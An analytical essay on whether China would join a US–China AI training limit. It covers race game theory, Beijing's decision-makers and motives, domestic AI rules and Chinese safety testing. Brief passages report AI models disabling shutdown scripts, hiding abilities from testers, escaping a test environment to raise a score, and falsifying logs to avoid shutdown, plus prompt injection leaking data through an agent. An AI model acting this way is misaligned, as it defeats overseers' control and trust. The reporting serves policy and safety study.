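A trailing country that was sure to lose would gain nothing by racing against the leader instead of holding back, which has a payoff of −24. But it would race if it saw more than about an 11 percent chance of overtaking. So China could race hard today and still prefer an agreement that stopped both countries. An observer could not tell from the racing alone whether China wanted to win or did not expect America to stop.

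Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who would refuse. In one of the four "worlds" their model produces, the leader pauses and the trailing country races. The conclusions differ because, in their model, a country that pauses still develops superintelligence, only more slowly and safely. The leader can therefore pause and probably still win. The trailing country expects to lose if it pauses, so it cuts corners to catch up.

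Both results can be right, for different agreements. A limit that stops both countries at the same level removes the leader's advantage, so the leader is more likely to object. Rules that only make both countries more careful let the leader keep its advantage, which gives the trailing country more reason to object. China might reject an American proposal for such rules even if Chinese leaders were afraid of losing control.

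Roussel and colleagues also find that countries would hold back with less fear of catastrophe than critics suppose. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a country that races, based on surveys of AI researchers. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what building superintelligence requires, a mutual pause is stable in their model once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A country would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were nearly nine times as bad. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range in which pausing makes sense. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

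### Races that unfold over time

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, start with a single decision in which the United States and China each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. This leaves out the years in which governments watch each other and adjust. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and coming second 40, because the loser can adopt the technology later, and that a country at the normal pace has a 30 percent chance of winning against one that accelerates. Accelerating against a rival at the normal pace then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 40), or 12. If the shared damage from haste is less than 12 for each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more, they are in a stag hunt. In both cases, restraint is not the best response to a rival that accelerates, because Abraham and colleagues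 assume that one country in a hurry is as dangerous as two.

In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until someone builds AGI, so what each earns from ordinary AI along the way also matters. Cooperation is easier if a steady pace brings good returns and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This threat is weaker if AGI is close, because a country that cheats may win before the punishment begins. On this view, a deal is easier to keep while AGI still looks some way off, but leaders may also see the least need for one then.

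But repeated dealings may not help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but choose to sabotage each other. Repeating the game made the rivalry worse, as did adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

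In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, companies that start level always race. If it is high, racing regardless is no longer stable, and both can settle into keeping pace with safety research. In between, either pattern can last, as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

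In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation requires the leader to wait while the follower races to catch up, and then both move forward together. Waiting like this would be hard in Washington. If safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make cooperation easier.

Researchers disagree about whether rivals should know more about each other. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams that could each cut safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity made disaster more likely, especially where taking risks counted for more than skill. They were surprised to find that more information about rivals also made disaster more likely. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that the effect can go either way. Rivals may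 relax if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn that they are close.

Fudenberg and Koh see secrecy as the greater problem, because a company that hides its progress can build up a lead before anyone responds. These findings concern different kinds of information. Learning how capable a rival is may lead one side to speed up, whereas learning that the rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too. Ideally, talks between the two governments would reveal more about whether each side has slowed down than about how capable it is.

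### The risk each government perceives

Governments act on the dangers they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose American leaders believe that p is 30 percent and q is 40 percent, while Chinese leaders believe they are 5 and 10 percent. China will race whatever America does. America would hold back if China did, but it expects China to race, so it races too. One unworried government, Chinese or American, is enough to start a race that the other did not want.

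The remedy depends on which of these situations the countries are in. If both already fear catastrophe, each needs assurance that the other will hold back, and expecting China to refuse can cause it to refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, that expectation changes nothing because each side would race anyway, and evidence about the danger would help more than promises or hotlines. What Chinese leaders believe about p is therefore one of the most important things to find out.

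Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are becoming more worried about AI. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the West, so we can infer little from it about Beijing. The trend in Washington has not been consistent either, since Trump revoked Biden's order.

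### Countries as single decision-makers

A common objection to all these models is that they treat a country as a single actor calculating its payoff. China's leaders, ministries, generals and companies want different things and may never agree on a value for C. Roussel and colleagues concede the point and call these internal contests "nested games". An American president who faces an election within four years may prefer a short-term gain to a policy that would serve the country better. Abraham and colleagues add that governments may read the same evidence differently, know things that their rivals don't, and act at different times.

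Decision-makers may also value the outcomes differently from the public. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that superintelligence might let a leader escape death from old age, which would make winning worth far more to the leader than to the country. The post's author doubted that government leaders think this way. More ordinary motives could matter as much. An official whose career depends on growth has a large A, and one whose superiors would blame them for an accident has a large C.

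The objection is a good reason not to treat 16.7 percent, or any other number here, as a prediction. It weakens the comparisons less, because decision-makers will still find racing less attractive as they perceive more danger, and restraint riskier if defeat looks unbearable to them. The numbers should reflect the judgments of the people who actually make the decision, who in China may be very few.

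## Find out who decides in Beijing and what they want

Xi Jinping would decide whether China accepted any major AI agreement. He leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and no parliament, court or electorate can overrule him. But he can't test a model or read a training log himself, so his view of AI's dangers depends on who briefs him.

Since the 2022 Party congress, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide for Americans preparing for talks with China, describes their roles. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds posts on the Party's commissions for national security and cyberspace, so he could quickly pass Xi a warning about a dangerous model. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and the national science programme, and probably hears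 more about what AI could do for growth. Both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. Below them, Vice Premier He Lifeng handles trade talks with Washington and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing handles industry.

The Chinese officials whom Americans meet may control very little. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the economic planners, the internet regulator or the army. It could run an incident channel, but it could not promise that a Chinese company would stop training a model unless Xi ordered the other ministries to cooperate.

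The table shows what each institution might gain or lose from a training limit. None of them has published a position on one, so most entries are inferences from the institutions' duties.

| Institution | What it controls | What it might gain | What it might lose | Could it block an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee | Final decisions | Protection for Party rule, and recognition as America's equal | A chance to overtake the United States | Yes |
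| Cyberspace Administration | Registration of AI services, data rules and censorship | A larger role in checking models | Sole control over what foreigners learn about them | It could delay one, and can reach Xi through Cai |
| Planning commission and industry ministry | Investment, data centres, chips and industrial standards | Perhaps easier access to foreign chips | Growth projects and progress towards chip self-sufficiency | They could argue strongly against a training limit |
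| Science ministry | Research funding | Joint safety research | Freedom to fund some AI research | Probably not alone |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | A diplomatic success | Little | No |
| State security and public security ministries | Intelligence, policing and cyber defence | Warning of attacks and accidents | Secrets, if inspectors came | They could probably stop intrusive inspections |
| Military | Weapons and military AI | Less risk of accidental war | Speed and secrecy | Probably, where its own systems are concerned |
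| AI companies | Models and engineers | Relief from a costly race | New products and sales | No, though they can lobby |
| Provincial governments | Local subsidies and data centres | Little | Investment and jobs | No, though they could enforce it weakly |

An incident channel poses little threat to any of these institutions, which may be one reason China accepted it. A training limit with inspections would give both the security services and the economic planners reason to object, and Xi would have to overrule them.

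He could overrule the companies more easily. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at President Biden's National Security Council, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation, that Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips but their own regulators won't let them buy what they want. So Beijing is willing to hold back its AI industry for national security. But it restricted these purchases to reduce China's dependence on America, which a training limit might increase.

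Some of the people building the models feel trapped. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slowed his company down, other companies' models would still make his skills obsolete, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him adding that he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. A limit that bound every company would stop competitors from pressing ahead while his company slowed down, but he would want to know who was enforcing it.

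### Comparing the motives of the two governments

Chinese leaders share some motives with American leaders but not others, while the argument for cooperation depends on both wanting much the same things.

Leaders in both countries want to stay in power, but China's have more to lose. An American president who fails loses an election, and no president serves more than two terms. If the Party fell, nearly everyone at the top could lose their career and perhaps their freedom. Gewirtz said that Xi's Party has "the most catastrophic worst-case scenario planning mentality" of any regime he could think of, and Sheehan said in the same conversation that its worst cases usually involve the United States. Fear for the regime therefore gives China's leaders a reason to avoid an uncontrollable AI, but also a reason not to let America build a powerful one first. In the two-country model, China would be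 less tempted to race alone but would need more assurance that America had stopped.

Economic growth probably matters more to Beijing as well. China's birth rate is low and its workforce is shrinking, and leaders hope that machines will fill the gap. An editor's note to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "messianic". The government wants AI to reach 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027. But China can get much of this growth by using existing models more widely, which MIRI's draft agreement would allow. A training limit might therefore do less damage to China's economic plans than to those of the United States, where just four companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

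Job losses give Chinese leaders a reason to be cautious about AI. In a risk framework updated in 2025, Chinese standards bodies warned, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that AI would make labour less valuable relative to capital and disrupt society. The 2024 version barely mentioned the subject. Leaders who fear mass unemployment might welcome slower AI progress, although limits on how companies use AI would address that fear more directly than limits on training.

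The desire for military advantage seems to be about equally strong in both countries, though the evidence from China is thin because its military reveals so little. The Asia Society describes teams, set up in 2018, that look for commercial breakthroughs the armed forces could use. Party writers also worry about what military AI might do, and American generals have the same reason to worry. In November 2026, Qing Yuan (青原) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that automated command systems leave people less time to decide and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

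Control of information matters far more in Beijing. The head of the Cyberspace Administration is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Sheehan says the Party first controlled the internet, then harnessed it, then governed it, and is repeating that sequence with AI. From 2021 to 2023, regulators focused on what algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots might spread. Once they felt secure, the government encouraged businesses to use AI everywhere, and it is now starting to deal with side effects such as addiction. This experience makes it easier for Beijing to impose rules on AI companies, but officials looking for forbidden speech may miss a model learning to evade human control. They would also dislike letting foreigners examine the system.

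China, as the challenger, could gain more international standing from an agreement than the United States could. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, notes that China's 2017 AI plan listed higher international status first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and growth. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that Xi used a Shanghai conference in July 2026 to present China as the champion of a new global AI order. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China would advance this ambition by negotiating a treaty as America's equal, but not by joining a system designed in Washington. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as saying that China would not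 accept "being folded passively" into safety frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

The case for a training limit depends most on fear of accidents, which has been a weaker motive in China than the others. When Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 framework why it gave more space to loss of control, they told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed the Trump administration. Sheehan heard that some Chinese officials dismissed it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed badly shaken. He also said that Chinese companies tested their models for extreme dangers far less than American companies did. In September, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate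 fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, suggests that the fear is growing. It warns that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but notes that the article doesn't call for AI development to slow down. *Qiushi*'s editors are unlikely to print a view the leadership considers unacceptable, but publication doesn't prove that Xi shares it. American leaders have not been consistently afraid either. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety until Mythos appeared.

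### The dispute over whether China is racing to superintelligence

What China would give up under a training limit depends on whether it is trying to build superintelligence or mainly trying to spread today's AI through its economy. Western analysts disagree about this, partly because they weigh plans, spending and speeches differently.

The case that Beijing wants AI for the economy begins with AI Plus, the government's programme to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Davos panel that the 2025 document setting out the programme never mentions AGI (Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* has the transcript). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they had found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that most of China's influential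 policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

China's own limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips are better evidence of what Beijing thinks than any document, because Beijing sacrifices computing power by imposing them. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get. Still, Beijing might be making that sacrifice now to build a chip industry for a longer race.

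The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The city of Beijing has backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and other places have started their own programmes. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

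Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Xi was speaking about AI in general. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean merely general-purpose AI. Several of the local programmes the article cites were competitions to find practical uses for AI. The article also treats AI Plus as a plan for AGI but quotes no passage from the programme that uses the term. Wu's statement is clear, but he speaks for a company.

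Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, think China is doing both. They say the state supports several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and robots that learn from the physical world.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, supports this view. Its goals include to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", and it separates this from building general-purpose models, so the term almost certainly means AGI here. But the goal doesn't appear in the plan's summary, and other official targets are mostly about putting AI to use. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not yet convinced that it will transform everything.

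Qian also explains why Americans may misread what Chinese scientists are doing. Leading American companies expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, with AI writing the code. Many Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence will also require robots that act in the world and learn from the results. This route would take longer, but it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Chinese companies still automate their research because it is useful, whatever they believe about AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but neither organization called its work recursive self-improvement.

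Others have since become more open about it. By November, according to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

On balance, Chinese companies are racing to catch up with the best American models, while the government puts most of its effort into using AI. The evidence doesn't show a national project to build superintelligence first. A training limit would therefore hurt some Chinese companies badly, but the leadership could still pursue its main economic goal.

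Chinese leaders could change their minds about AGI in weeks, but they would still need years to overcome their chip shortage. AI Plus funds data centres and engineers that a future superintelligence project could use. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, said in December 2025 that he was relieved China did not seem convinced of AGI, but that a country that comes late to a technology has to spend more to catch up and might do something dangerous. Signs of a change would include an order to pool companies' chips in one project, an end to the limits on foreign chips, or a ban on publishing the best models.

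### How far advisers speak for the leadership

The Chinese experts best known abroad tend to be more worried about AI than the officials who run the country. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has signed international statements on limits AI should never cross. Zeng Yi runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing and sits on a UN advisory body. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance.

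They have several ways to reach the leadership. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue founded and that has Fu as its honorary dean. Yao and Xue also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links research institutes. Others use Party media. Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety had to come first with superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts in English, with a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's.

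Lao Mein (2023), a blogger in China, doubted that any of this would matter. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* asked readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few Americans wanted a treaty to limit AI, just as Washington was trying to cripple China's AI. Such a conversation is less far-fetched now that the warning about human survival has appeared in *Qiushi*. But experts who reach China's leaders don't necessarily argue for restraint. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, is interested in building AGI through machines that act in the world. Yu Xiaohui heads a research academy under the industry ministry. Yu's (2026) *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), mentioned leaks of sensitive data and lost jobs, but mainly described AI as a source of growth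 and a contest that China had to win.

None of the safety experts has formal authority to negotiate. Colville also suspects that Beijing finds them useful because their concern for safety makes China look responsible abroad. If so, the government can still learn from them. Their statements show which ideas people can safely express in China, and are better evidence of policy when a ministry acts on them. Even sympathetic writers in the official press add conditions. Zhang Hongshi (张洪石, 2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), recommended that countries share information about AI risks, provided China protected its national security and development interests.

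### Split authority in Washington

American experts and officials are similarly divided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other civilian agency, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office both want a leading role. Treasury Secretary Bessent manages the talks with China, although his department has little experience with AI. A June 2026 executive order lets the government examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the companies agree.

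The greater difference is in who can undo a decision. Xi can impose an agreement on reluctant ministries and companies for as long as he rules. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and AI companies can lobby against it or challenge the resulting rules in court. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. The Asia Society notes that the AI channel that Biden's officials opened with China in 2024 did not continue after the change of administration.

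## Examine how China regulates AI at home

Xi's government could leave Chinese AI companies alone, so the rules it imposes on them are evidence of what it fears. A rule that delays a product costs China money and may set it back against the United States. Such a rule requires a much greater sacrifice than a speech, so it can be a costly signal, an action that a government would be unlikely to take unless it were sincere.

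A rule shows only that the government worries about the problem the rule addresses. Censoring chatbots is expensive for Chinese companies, but the requirement is evidence that the Party fears dissent, not that it fears losing control of AI. Voluntary guidance is weak evidence of concern about the dangers it mentions, because companies can ignore it and so it costs them little.

### What companies must do

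China has no general AI law. Ministries instead issue rules for particular products and activities. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a general law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vague, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and tests models. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against passing a single law soon, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

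| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data and no forbidden content. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and registration | Political control, privacy and consumer protection |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | AI services and online platforms | Visible labels on AI-made content and hidden markers in the files | Fraud and false information |
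| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Mainly the state | Support for AI development and better monitoring of its risks | Growth and security |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | An ethics committee must review AI projects before they proceed | Research ethics |
| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Services that offer continuous emotional interaction | Help for users in crisis, special modes for children and no virtual partners for minors | Mental health and child protection |
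| AI Safety Governance Framework, third version, September 2026 | Nobody directly | Nothing compulsory. It advises developers, operators and users | Everything from false answers to loss of control |

The 2023 measures give regulators their most power over developers, because a company can't legally launch a major public chatbot until it has registered with the Cyberspace Administration. TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards, listed 31 risks for developers to check before registering. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, but it doesn't include loss of control over AI. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable.

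The measures also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a much more capable model for its own researchers without registering it. MIRI's draft agreement would have inspectors approve large training runs in advance, whereas Chinese regulators mostly examine a finished product shortly before release.

The ethics rules come closer to a check before training, because a committee has to review a project before it starts. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed that phrase. However, a company can set up its own committee, so colleagues of the people running a project may decide whether to stop it.

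Lawmakers added a clause on AI when they amended the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. The same issue describes a TC260 guide to AI emergencies that sorts incidents by severity. The guide is modest, but it would be useful for an incident channel with Washington, because Chinese officials would need an agreed way to decide which accidents are serious enough to report.

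### How loss of control entered the standards

TC260 has dealt with catastrophic risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likened the first version, from 2024, to a "declaration" of goals and principles. In the second, published in September 2025, TC260 warned that criminals could use open models to build malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the proposed remedies "unsatisfying" because they only called for better assessment of the security flaws that open models pass on.

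The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), discusses loss of control at much greater length. In the preface, TC260 notes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks people to watch whether they will still be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real computers to get a better score. This resembles the OpenAI incident that worried Amodei.

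TC260 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks in the same opening paragraph that makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese and American negotiators could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent but mean partly different things by "safety".

The framework isn't binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in a state television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Companies therefore have some reason to follow it. The document includes a full English translation, so its drafters evidently wanted foreigners to read it and may have written some of its language for them.

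Other official bodies have moved in the same direction, though slowly. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave chatbot data leaks medium priority. It ranked loss of control of AGI lower, at "medium-low", because it thought this was unlikely soon, though it would be very severe.

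Three months later CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building another benchmark, for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

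Officials reacted much faster to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national cyber emergency team warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that made the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the program. By spring it had also published a 90-page report on agents, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats were practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the proposed safeguards included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

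In March TC260 also set up a working group for AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and one of the vice-chairs comes from a police research institute. At the first meeting Zhou proposed that countries explore recognising one another's safety tests. That would be a small step towards common testing, and the proposal is notable because it came from inside the body that writes the standards. The committee's priorities for 2026 were more immediate, and included agents, companions, guardrails and data protection.

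### What Chinese developers test and publish

Companies could do more than the rules require, and a few have started to. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cited the figure and argued that Beijing should demand more of its own industry before trying to set global rules.

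Counting individual models makes the record look worse. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. This is compatible with Concordia AI's count, which includes any developer that reports on one model a year, even if it releases dozens. The SemiAnalysis figure also includes years when models were much weaker. Companies may also test models in private, which outsiders can't verify.

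Some recent behaviour is more encouraging. In August 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run and alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that it did so because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals publish freely, although a much smaller one than keeping the model closed would. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which compared the model's abilities to those of American systems, noted that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with such models while some American ones slowed their releases.

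DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of one of its models (Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. ByteDance set up a safety department in the autumn. In December, Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that it was becoming harder for the industry to treat safety as a side issue.

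Chinese research on frontier safety is also growing. Thorbecke put the rise in monthly papers at roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, from about 36 papers to 57 according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the growth is better evidence of scientists' interests than of companies' habits. Some of the work deals directly with loss of control. Researchers at a Beijing university and the phone company China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, and agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs to keep running.

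### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found serious weaknesses. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

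CAICT, a state body, therefore knew in 2025 that popular Chinese models would help attackers. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* pointed out that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which spares companies embarrassment but prevents customers and foreign governments from telling which models are dangerous.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and foreign models using a risk index that combines a model's ability to do harm with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that, over a year, the highest score of any model rose 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax scored badly at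 first, then improved on cyberattacks.

Later results were mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, but the scores may not be fully comparable because Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July. The organisation is well placed to judge Chinese companies, but it is also paid to advise and test them and belongs to TC260's working group. These ties make its criticism of them more persuasive and its praise slightly less so.

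Shanghai AI Lab has gone furthest in specifying when development should stop. It drew up a framework with Concordia AI in which crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning of danger, and crossing a "red line" means a model's development or use should be suspended. The lab tested recent frontier models in seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Some reached the yellow zone, but none crossed a red line. Chinese companies don't have to follow the framework. Still, a training limit would need something close to the idea that some test results should halt development, and a leading state-backed laboratory has already put that idea into practical form.

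### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several of the country's best-known advisers helped to found. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association doesn't appear to test models itself. It was launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, and its Chinese name puts development before safety.

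The association's members include Tsinghua University, whose address it uses, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Another member is a centre under the industry ministry that works on general industrial development and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may be there to advocate for development or just to coordinate. They find the association's claim to government backing credible but can't establish the exact relationship. They suspect that Beijing supports the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

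Elmgren, Singer and Guest suggested treating the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of the association's influence. The association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, and the organisers released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. But it was unclear who would carry out the plan. In October, the three researchers still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025).

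American scientists can use the association to find out what their Chinese counterparts fear, but it can't commit China to anything. If an agreement required testing, CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab would be better able to do it.

### Whether Beijing would restrain its own companies

Optimists can point out that Beijing has repeatedly hurt its own companies when it saw a danger. In November 2020 regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was to begin. In 2021 they limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Neither decision needed a new law. The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants a formal power to suspend dangerous AI projects, but Xi could stop a training run without one. On this view, the rules on frontier AI are weak because leaders don't yet think the danger is pressing. Their assessment may be changing, since the Cyberspace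 Administration, which has long focused on speech, flagged both loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks in September 2026.

Sceptics reply that regulators are strict about politics and children and lenient about most other things. A draft of the AI companion rules required a person to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts many everyday tools. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise found that companies treat safety as a compliance duty and that regulators care more about content than catastrophic risks. It also noted that safety testing competes for China's scarce chips. Companies short of chips for training therefore have a reason to do less testing.

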